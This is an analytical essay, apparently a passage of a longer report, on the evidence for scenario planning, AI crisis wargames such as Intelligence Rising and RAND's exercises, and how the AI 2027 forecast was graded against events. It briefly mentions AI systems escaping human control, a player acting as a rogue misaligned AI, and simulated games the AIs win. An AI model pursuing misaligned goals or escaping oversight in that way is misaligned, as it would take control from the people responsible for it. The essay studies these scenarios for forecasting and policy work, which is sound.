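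Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group, or because the MBA students were more familiar with what they were forecasting. Neither result on its own shows better judgement. A wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow, and researchers can't check a fifty-year forecast made in 1996 until 2046.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field experiments in workshops where US transport agencies were choosing real investments for the next thirty years. The participants were experts such as freight company executives and government planners. Each expert answered a questionnaire, read one scenario, discussed it with a group, voted on the investments and answered the questionnaire again. In the afternoon the groups presented their verdicts to each other, and everyone answered the questionnaire a final time. At a US ocean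 port, the experts assessed 15 investments and changed 198 of their 285 judgements (69.5 per cent) between the first questionnaire and the last. Their average confidence was almost unchanged, at 81.1 per cent in the first and 81.4 per cent in the last. In a workshop at a state transport department, experts also changed many of their judgements, with no overall shift in confidence.

The direction of the changes depended on which scenario an expert had read. At the port, 62 of the judgements that changed after the first scenario concerned investments the group had found useful in that scenario, and 63 per cent of these became more favourable. Another 70 concerned investments the group had found wasteful, and 69 per cent of these became less favourable. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so an expert's advice about a real port depended partly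 on chance. Part of this effect comes from the method, because each expert's own vote helped to decide which investments counted as useful. Even so, briefing ministers with a single vivid AI scenario could skew their judgement in the same way. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37 per cent of their judgements, against 71 per cent overall.

The last workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people keep their options open. Twenty-seven experts chose an investment strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure. Before working through several scenarios, they chose the least flexible strategy, which committed the money to specific projects, 65 per cent of the time. Afterwards, this fell to 50 per cent, and support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12 to 23 per cent. The shift is sizeable, but there was no control group. Participants could also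 see from the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, and after a day spent discussing uncertainty, they could easily guess which answer the organisers would approve of. The significance test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although only 27 people gave them.

### Experiments on choices

The remaining student experiment examined framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. A manager with this bias might support a plan that saves 60 jobs out of 100 but reject one that loses 40. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the bias and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their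 own decisions, and people who have just put effort into a method may think well of the decision it produced.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) later compared scenarios directly with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery that had several goals and a very uncertain future. Some used a decision tool that presented scenarios, and others one that presented forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst cases.

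Whether that is an improvement depends on how likely the worst cases are. In the payoff table for the automation of AI research, an official who pays more attention to take-off will move from waiting towards building capacity or preparing a halt. That change is sensible if the chance of take-off is 15 per cent, but would do more harm than good if it is 1 per cent. The fishery experiment shows that scenarios make people more cautious, which an organisation might or might not need.

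Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, studied people who stick with a strategy after it has stopped working. Participants played a business simulation over several rounds and could succeed only by changing strategy partway through. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when a player had done very well with the old strategy. This is discouraging, because organisations with a long run of success probably have the most trouble noticing that conditions have changed. The game was also designed to reward switching. If the old strategy had still been the best one, encouraging players to switch would have hurt them.

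Scenarios can make decisions worse even on a simple task. In an experiment on product demand, some participants saw only past sales, while others also saw a best-case and a worst-case scenario. Those given scenarios made less accurate forecasts and set production further from the optimal level. They seem to have focused on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other.

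### Why detailed stories seem likelier than they are

The probability of a whole scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If p₁ is the probability of the first step, p₂ the probability of the second once the first has happened, and so on, then

P(whole story) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the threat model for automated AI research has five steps, beginning with a company handing over its research to AI and ending with AI systems escaping control, and that each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier steps have happened. The probability that every step so far has happened then falls from 80 per cent after the first step to 64, 51, 41 and finally 33 per cent. The full scenario will therefore probably not happen, even though each step is likely.

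Most people's intuitions do not follow this arithmetic. The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. It is a mistake because whenever both events happen, each one happens. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure. The invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to picture.

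Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also lead people to underestimate the overall risk, because the 33 per cent covers only one story and people could lose control of AI systems in many other ways. To estimate the overall risk, a forecaster has to add up the probabilities of the separate routes, and people are bad at that too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts imagine many scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Mind Wide Open*, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent, because each outcome seemed more likely once the expert had a story for it.

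Rescaling the figures to total 100 again only partly corrects them. Suppose an expert first gives four outcomes 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and after the exercise gives them 55, 45, 35 and 23, which add up to 158. Dividing by 1.58 gives about 35, 28, 22 and 15. The total is now right, but the least likely outcome has gone from 10 to 15 per cent although the expert has learned nothing new about the world.

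The exercise also made the experts less accurate, since they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. Topic specialists whom Tetlock classed as "foxes" did worst. Foxes are open-minded thinkers, and in most of Tetlock's research they forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Hedgehogs were less affected by this exercise because they tend to dismiss odd possibilities. The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence against scenarios than the 158 per cent, because it depends on how a few events turned out. Quebec's voters, for example, rejected sovereignty in 1995 by little more than one percentage point. If they had voted the other way, the experts with the most vivid scenarios might have looked more accurate.

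Many practitioners would say that Tetlock tested scenarios for a purpose they don't serve. Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, say that a good scenario is "plausible, not probable" and is meant to stretch the imagination. That fairly describes the aim, but Tetlock's experts still treated vivid scenarios as more probable, and officials who have to set a budget will probably do the same. A planner can guard against this by asking participants to write down their probabilities before the exercise and to justify any later change by something other than the story.

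### Scenario planning and company performance

If scenario planning improves judgement, organisations that use it should perform better. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared companies and found that scenario planning was associated with faster growth, higher profitability and a higher return on capital. Phadnis and colleagues object that the causation could run the other way, since stronger companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning. These companies can afford to hire planners, and their executives have time for workshops.

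Good management could also cause both scenario use and faster growth. Suppose half of all companies are well managed and grow by 6 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 2 per cent. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the well-managed companies use scenarios, against 20 per cent of the others, and that scenarios have no effect on growth. The companies that use scenarios will then grow by 5 per cent on average and the others by about 3.3 per cent, so a researcher who compared the two groups could wrongly conclude that scenarios increase growth.

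The obvious remedy is to follow the same companies for years and see what happens after they take up scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues explain why researchers have not done this. Companies rarely publish how they make strategy, and each practises scenario planning in its own way, so two companies that report using it may be doing quite different things. A company's results also depend on many things besides its decisions. A European Environment Agency review collected 52 evaluations of scenario planning but still found a shortage of research, which left little guidance on how to make scenarios more useful to policymakers.

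Much of the newer evidence consists of case studies. Ramirez and colleagues describe two companies that built scenarios by challenging their own "ghost scenario", the unstated view of the future on which their existing strategy was based. Fazer, a Finnish food company, had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. After its exercise in 2024, it began to consider what would happen to the crops it depends on if those efforts failed. Unum, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, developed scenarios in early 2025 about how many jobs AI would displace and how far the government would intervene. Its executives saw them in March, two months before a draft of the company's 2030 strategy was due to the board.

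The Fazer case is a believable example of people noticing something they had overlooked. For Unum, Ramirez and colleagues report greater clarity about how the main uncertainties might affect the strategy, but they don't name any decision that changed. Two of the four authors work at the companies, and the paper doesn't compare the companies with a similar one that didn't use scenarios.

### How a crisis exercise on AI runs

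*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes the usual tabletop exercise, in which the organisers give every team the same prompts and each team works out its own response under time pressure and reports back. These exercises need far less equipment than technical simulations, and people without a technical background can take part.

The longest-running example on AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game conceived by Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a standard session has four to twelve players and takes about four hours. The players become political leaders and their advisers, or the heads of technology companies. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years, or five to seven rounds. In the original free-form version, players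 could do whatever they liked, openly or in secret, and an expert facilitator decided the outcome. Later versions have set rules for resources, research and random events, so sessions are more alike and the facilitator needs less expertise.

Each of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulates a single meeting. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The players work out what the crisis means for national security, debate the options their staffs present, and recommend one to the president. Girven, also of RAND, counts 52 such sessions in about a year, each lasting two hours and using one of nine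 scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session.

The AI Futures Project's exercise runs at the pace of events in *AI 2027* and includes a player who acts as the AI. That player draws the AI's goals from a mixture, some aligned with human intentions and others not. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-hand account by someone who played a rogue AI in a group of about a dozen people. Other players acted as the US president and a chief of staff, and a single player represented everyone who works on AI safety.

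### Changed beliefs

The title of that account reports a change of belief, and other players have probably had similar experiences. Such reports can't show how common the change is or how long it lasts, because people whose beliefs didn't change seldom write about the exercise. CSER says that it surveys Intelligence Rising players before and after each game. But Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), who review 43 games, base their account of how players' beliefs changed on the facilitators' impressions. Facilitators see a great deal, but they also have an incentive to think that their sessions work.

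Even a good before-and-after survey would not show whether players' new beliefs were more accurate than their old ones. One of CSER's stated purposes for the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. A game can do that whether or not players had underestimated the risks, and Tetlock's experts show how easily people raise their estimates too far.

RAND has enough sessions for a more informative test. With 13 players each, its 52 sessions provide nearly 700 places, far more than the 27 experts in the transport workshop on flexibility. RAND could assign players to its scenarios at random, as Phadnis and colleagues did with their transport experts, and ask everyone the same questions before and after. If players who faced the robot insurgency became more worried about losing control of AI, and players who faced an engineered virus became more worried about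 biological threats, that would suggest that people become more afraid of whatever they have just rehearsed. If both groups changed their answers in the same direction on a question that neither scenario had dramatised, such as how quickly the government could reach a decision, that would look more like learning.

### Evidence about how the world would behave

Some readers treat what happens in a game as evidence about the future. In the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, races between developers repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players had trouble keeping the international agreements they reached, cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises changed the course of events. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) opens by saying that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition.

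Forty-three games can't validate that. Although the players made their own choices, the designers had decided which actors existed, what each of them wanted, what research was possible and what followed from each move. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their own biases. Playing more games averages out the differences between groups of players but doesn't correct errors in the rules. Under one rule of the original game, play typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged, so players could learn something about the route to such AI but not about whether it would arrive.

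Changing the set-up can reverse the result. One person who played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise reported opposite endings. In one, the US government was competent and very worried about AI, and humanity won easily by pausing development. In the other, China was the competent and worried power but had less leverage over the leading companies, and the AIs won easily. Comparing versions helps show what a plan depends on, but not how likely humanity is to win, since the organisers chose which government would be competent.

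The same problem affects exercises that end in policy advice. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios for 2030. The main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. But three of the five scenarios included superintelligence from the start, and the organisers had chosen all five to draw attention to neglected risks. The advice may be right, but it has to be supported by the background evidence on AI progress rather than by the discussion.

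Exercises also simplify people. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency preparedness, a policymaker complained that in tabletop exercises "we're dealing with a kind of blank human", without the relationships and misunderstandings that shape how a real crowd behaves. The study tried simulations in which language models play the people, and concluded that they are most likely to be worth the effort when planners can observe the normal situation directly, change things they control and discuss the results in practical terms. An evacuation can meet all three conditions, but planners preparing for the first AGI crisis have no normal situation to observe, so they cannot check the simulated behaviour against real behaviour.

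Even an exercise with a poor scenario can provide some evidence about its players, such as when the officials who would handle a real crisis can't agree on who has the authority to act. The evidence is weaker when a researcher plays the cabinet secretary, or when the meeting lasts two hours and nothing is at stake. Girven's sessions mixed policymakers with researchers, technologists and industry leaders, so the results partly reflect how these participants imagined a cabinet would behave.

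### Gaps in plans

Practitioners can answer most of these objections by claiming less for their exercises. *Rehearsing the future* defends tabletop exercises as a way to uncover blind spots and practise judgement under pressure, which written strategies can't provide. An exercise used this way doesn't have to predict anything. A single game can reveal that a plan relies on a legal power that doesn't exist, and that finding holds even if the crisis in the game never happens.

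In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to test their strategies against the arrival of AGI. According to *AGI animals wargame*, moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside, and mass mobilisation struggled against political crackdowns. A movement that relies on mass mobilisation needs some idea of what it would do if governments stopped tolerating protest, and the exercise gave its leaders a reason to work that out. It doesn't show that AGI will bring crackdowns, which may have happened in the game because of how the organisers designed it.

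RAND also turns problems that arise during exercises into proposals. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, list capabilities that the US government could develop, including better biological surveillance and early warning, along with playbooks for using them. The Ottawa workshop also produced recommendations. It is much harder to find a documented case in which a government or company rewrote a named part of its plan after an AI exercise from 2025 or 2026 and said that the exercise was the reason. Some changes may be secret, since officials have good reasons not to publish the weaknesses in their crisis plans. Outsiders then have to rely on the organisers' own assessment, such as RAND's statement that it has run hundreds of simulations and that they help people make better decisions in a crisis.

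The practitioners' reply is good, but finding gaps is not quite enough. An inventive group can find a gap in any plan, and no organisation can close them all. To decide which to close first, it needs some idea of how likely each crisis is and how much harm the gap would do, which the exercise does not show. A smooth session is also poor evidence that a plan is sound, because the organisers may have left out the event that would make it fail. An organisation can learn more if it writes down its plan before the exercise, records each change it makes because of a gap, and then tests the revised plan with different players and a crisis the planners have not seen.

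## Checking scenarios against what happened

The organisers of a crisis exercise invent its events. To learn whether such events are a good guess about the future, an organisation has to write down what it expects, wait, and compare that with what happens. The AI Futures Project has done this publicly for its scenario *AI 2027*, and the grade it gave itself depends heavily on choices it made while grading.

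### From a story to a score

A grader first has to find which of a scenario's claims anyone could check. Such a claim names a quantity, a value and a date, and preferably the source that will settle the matter. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, contains many of these. One is that the best AI system would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, by mid-2025. *AI 2027* also claims that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that companies would update their models "frequently", but two careful graders could disagree about both of those claims. One reader took "frequently" to mean every day or every week, and gave the claim about updates a B or B-minus.

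If a claim comes with a probability, the grader can use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasts are enough to show the arithmetic:

- 80 per cent, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
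- 30 per cent, and the event does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The score is the average, 0.065. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50 per cent every time gets 0.25.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events they rate as 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give. It takes dozens of forecasts to establish this, and a calibrated forecaster may still know very little. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

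*AI 2027* can't be given a Brier score, because its authors attached no probabilities to most of its claims, which they didn't consider equally likely. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, explains that they tried to choose the most likely course for the large questions, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For instance, they gave the AI systems in the story a specific set of goals, and Lifland recalls putting the chance of those goals at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. An error in that detail would hardly count against the authors, since they expected it, but a grader who doesn't know the probability can't tell how much the error matters.

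### The authors' grading of *AI 2027*

The team therefore graded the speed of events instead. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which came out in February, describes a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
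4. Make the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

The estimate in step 3 is a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The leading company's valuation gives a rough illustration. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so the multiplier is about a third.

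| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuations of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI Futures Project concluded that progress across all the quantitative measures was running at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. Without the grouping, the mean across individual predictions is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent.

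The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, the processing power available for AI, and compute grew mostly as predicted. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would need to average only 0.53 to produce an overall mean of 0.75. The team preferred the category average because its main uncertainty is about how capable a given amount of compute makes an AI system, so it didn't want compute to dominate the grade. That argument is reasonable, and the choice lowered the team's own grade, but it also affects the forecast. Kokotajlo later calculated that 75 per cent of the scenario's pace would bring fully automated coding in mid-2027, and 60 per cent would bring it in early 2028.

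One of the measures has two grades because the graph the team originally shared contained an error. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a coding task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which *AI 2027* comes true. The original graph showed a steeper curve, and growth was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve predicted. Progress was therefore on schedule compared with the model's actual output, but a third slower than predicted compared with the published graph. The team disclosed both figures, though a less candid grader could have reported only the 1.04.

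The grade for how much AI speeds up software research is arguably unfairly harsh, according to the AI Futures Project. After *AI 2027* came out, the team decided that it had overestimated this speed-up for early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, so there appeared to have been almost no progress, although the tools had clearly improved.

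The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of these were easy. It admits that a long passage on how companies train models to follow written principles was already true at publication. Another prediction was that no unprovoked incident in 2025 would be as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. The team lists the "MechaHitler" episode, involving xAI's chatbot Grok, as a possible counterexample, because users had prompted some but not all of the behaviour.

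When the team graded the scenario again in August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. This grade covers different predictions from February's, so the increase does not by itself show that progress had sped up. The update reports that the team had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which include the large miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute predictions. The largest error was now on public concern about AI, and the team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. It may be right, since its survey showed no rise in concern in a year when AI seemed to become much more prominent, though people rarely look for a better measure after a prediction succeeds.

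The story's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", held up well. The mid-2026 section was less accurate. In it, China consolidates its AI projects and prioritises compute, which the team saw no sign of, and the leading American company becomes secure against organised cybercriminals and insiders, which the team doubted. A government might base a plan on either assumption, but neither has much effect on an average multiplier.

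### Forecasts that moved both ways

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, with AGI defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By January 2026, their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Several newspapers overstated the change by comparing the year originally considered most likely with a new median.

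Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025 because of corrections to the team's model and a METR trial of AI coding tools. Experienced programmers in that trial worked 19 per cent more slowly with the tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

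The forecast timelines shortened again in 2026. The next table gives the median forecasts for the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

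*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives reasons for the April change that outsiders can inspect. METR had published a revised test and results for new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the task length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought full automation required from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last reason is a personal judgement, and it's hard to say what would have counted against it.

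The grading of *AI 2027* had little influence on these dates. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of it. The rest came from trends in task length, company revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers. The team was encouraged that the three methods gave similar dates, but concedes that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 per cent chance that AI able to replace a company's entire human research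 staff would arrive before 2029. All the team's forecasters now expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress.

This tested a forecast with a probability attached, and the model failed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4 per cent. The team had lengthened its timelines in December 2025 partly because it expected this effect to be smaller. METR is uncertain about its estimate, however, and would not be surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2.

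The episode also exposes a weakness in the pace multiplier. In step 4, the forecaster assumes that events which have run at 65 per cent of the scenario's speed will continue at about that rate, unless there is something else to adjust for. But *AI 2027* describes AI research speeding up because AI does more of it. A low grade for the slow early months can't show whether that acceleration will come, and in February the speed-up of software research was one of the measures that lagged behind.

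### Graders outside the team

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from autumn 2025, judged the scenario more generously than its authors did. It put reality about one month behind the scenario and found that essentially every prediction for August had come true by the end of September. This is hard to reconcile with the SWE-bench prediction, since the best score was still only about 81 per cent at the end of the year. The review acknowledges that the August predictions were the easiest to verify.

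FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who had contributed to the original timelines work, so they were only partly outsiders. In 2025 they thought the scenario was far-fetched and expected superhuman coders in 2032. A year later they found many parallels with events. In the scenario, for example, an AI becomes a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and that this ability had emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model.

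Another parallel is looser. In the story, a company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026, the US Defense Secretary labelled all of Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some of the government's terms. A lenient grader would count this as a hit because safety had become politically suspect in both cases, but a strict one would not. Anyone who reads a long story after the event will find some matches, and FutureSearch says it can't measure how many details were right or how close they came. It also noticed that China had done little of what it does in the story. FutureSearch then moved its forecast by one year, to 2031.

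### Forecasts by larger groups

Surveys avoid some of these difficulties because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people about what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

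| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
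| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five benchmarks and missed the other three by 7 to 20 points. Their revenue forecasts were much less accurate, even though they were more bullish about AI than almost anyone. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure and threefold annual growth would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. This difference in accuracy matters to governments because they have to prepare for effects on the economy and security more than for test scores.

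Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in several areas. The median answers were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score of these medians is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but the largest error was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which bear directly on catastrophe. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give meaningful help to non-experts. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

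People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar in 2025, when it scored the short-term forecasts that participants in its tournament had made in 2022. Participants' accuracy had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk. The experts and superforecasters, who had failed to converge on the risk of extinction, were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts had given 8.6 per cent. It did so in July 2025.

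### Revision without scores

When the UK government updated its 2023 set of scenarios for 2030, it published an account of the changes but did not grade the old scenarios against events. Some changes responded to events. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because AI now seemed unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if progress slowed. Others corrected the first edition. "AI on a Knife Edge", the predecessor of "Take-Off", had scored 4 out of 5 for safety even though it covered misaligned AI, so officials cut the score to 1. They also merged one scenario into "Take-Off" and added a more hopeful one, "Augmented Growth", to balance risks and opportunities.

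The written reasons are useful, but they don't show which judgements from 2023 were good. The scores can't show this either, because they are relative to the time they were given. Officials lowered the capability score for the scenario about widely available open models from 3 to 1 to show a slowdown, but a 1 in 2026 describes much more capable systems than a 1 would have in 2023. The record is also inconsistent about Slow Burn, which gets a 2 for access to AI models in the list of changes but a 3 in the scenario itself.

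The officials had no probabilities to score, but they could still have compared the scenarios with what happened. If each scenario included a few dated indicators, such as the length of task an AI system could complete by the end of 2027, the next team could see which scenarios had matched events and which experts had anticipated the changes. This would take little extra work, and nobody would have to say which scenario was most likely.

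### Why quiet years prove little

Scoring works worst for catastrophes, the events that matter most. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe next year at 1 per cent, and another puts it at 10 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, the first forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted both equally should now put a weight of about 52 per cent on the first and 48 per cent on the second. If both repeat their forecasts every year, it takes 25 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the first by 10 to 1.

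The comparison is even less informative when the forecasts cover a longer period. If the two figures are for the whole century, a hundred years without a catastrophe favour the lower one by the same 1.1 to 1, and a single such year by about 1.001 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by 10 to 1. An organisation therefore can't conclude from a decade without a catastrophe that the people who worried were wrong. The survey and tournament results also suggest that people's accuracy in forecasting benchmarks has little to do with their views on extinction, so the organisation can't treat the worried group's good record on benchmarks as support for its view of extinction.

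### Objections to the graders and to the forecasts

People who grade their own scenarios can choose which claims to count, how to weight them and when to stop counting. The AI Futures Project has been open about its choices and published a spreadsheet of its predictions and results, so others can recalculate the grade. It would be better to set the grading rules when the scenario is published and have someone with no stake in the result apply them.

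Vague claims are harder to correct. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to state Anthropic's prediction that very powerful AI would exist by early 2027 precisely enough to be proved wrong. It points out that even the probability Anthropic had in mind was unclear, though phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50 per cent. The author expected the prediction to have clearly failed by the middle of 2027. The post also offers a milder, checkable forecast that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

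Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers adopted it as an industry plan and invested to keep up with it, so its accuracy is partly a result of their efforts. A warning can instead help prevent what it predicts. In November 2026 the *AI 2027* team called for a pause in frontier AI development. If companies agree to one and superhuman researchers don't arrive in 2027, the forecast won't have failed, because since August the team has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible way to state a forecast that people may act on, but the forecast couldn't be scored if a pause took place.

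Sarma and colleagues argue more broadly that AGI forecasting cannot be validated, because AGI has not arrived and so nobody has a record of predicting it. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, which found the experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. There is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more here. The tests used to measure AI progress are also suspect. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the tests in the forecasting survey, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when the company announced a high score. A forecaster can predict such a score correctly without learning much about what the model can do.

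Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute, the flow of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates as robust signals, and forecasts of specific years as weak ones. They also argue that the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 has little practical importance. That goes too far, because an agency that needs 17 months to notice a sign, get a decision and train its staff would be ready for AGI in 2030 but might well be too late for 2027.

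### Grading the steps along the way

Defenders of scored scenarios can accept most of this criticism and still argue that grading intermediate steps is the best check available. The alternative is to judge a scenario by how convincing it sounds, and Tetlock's experiments show that this works badly. Sarma and colleagues themselves want researchers to compare models' predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in.

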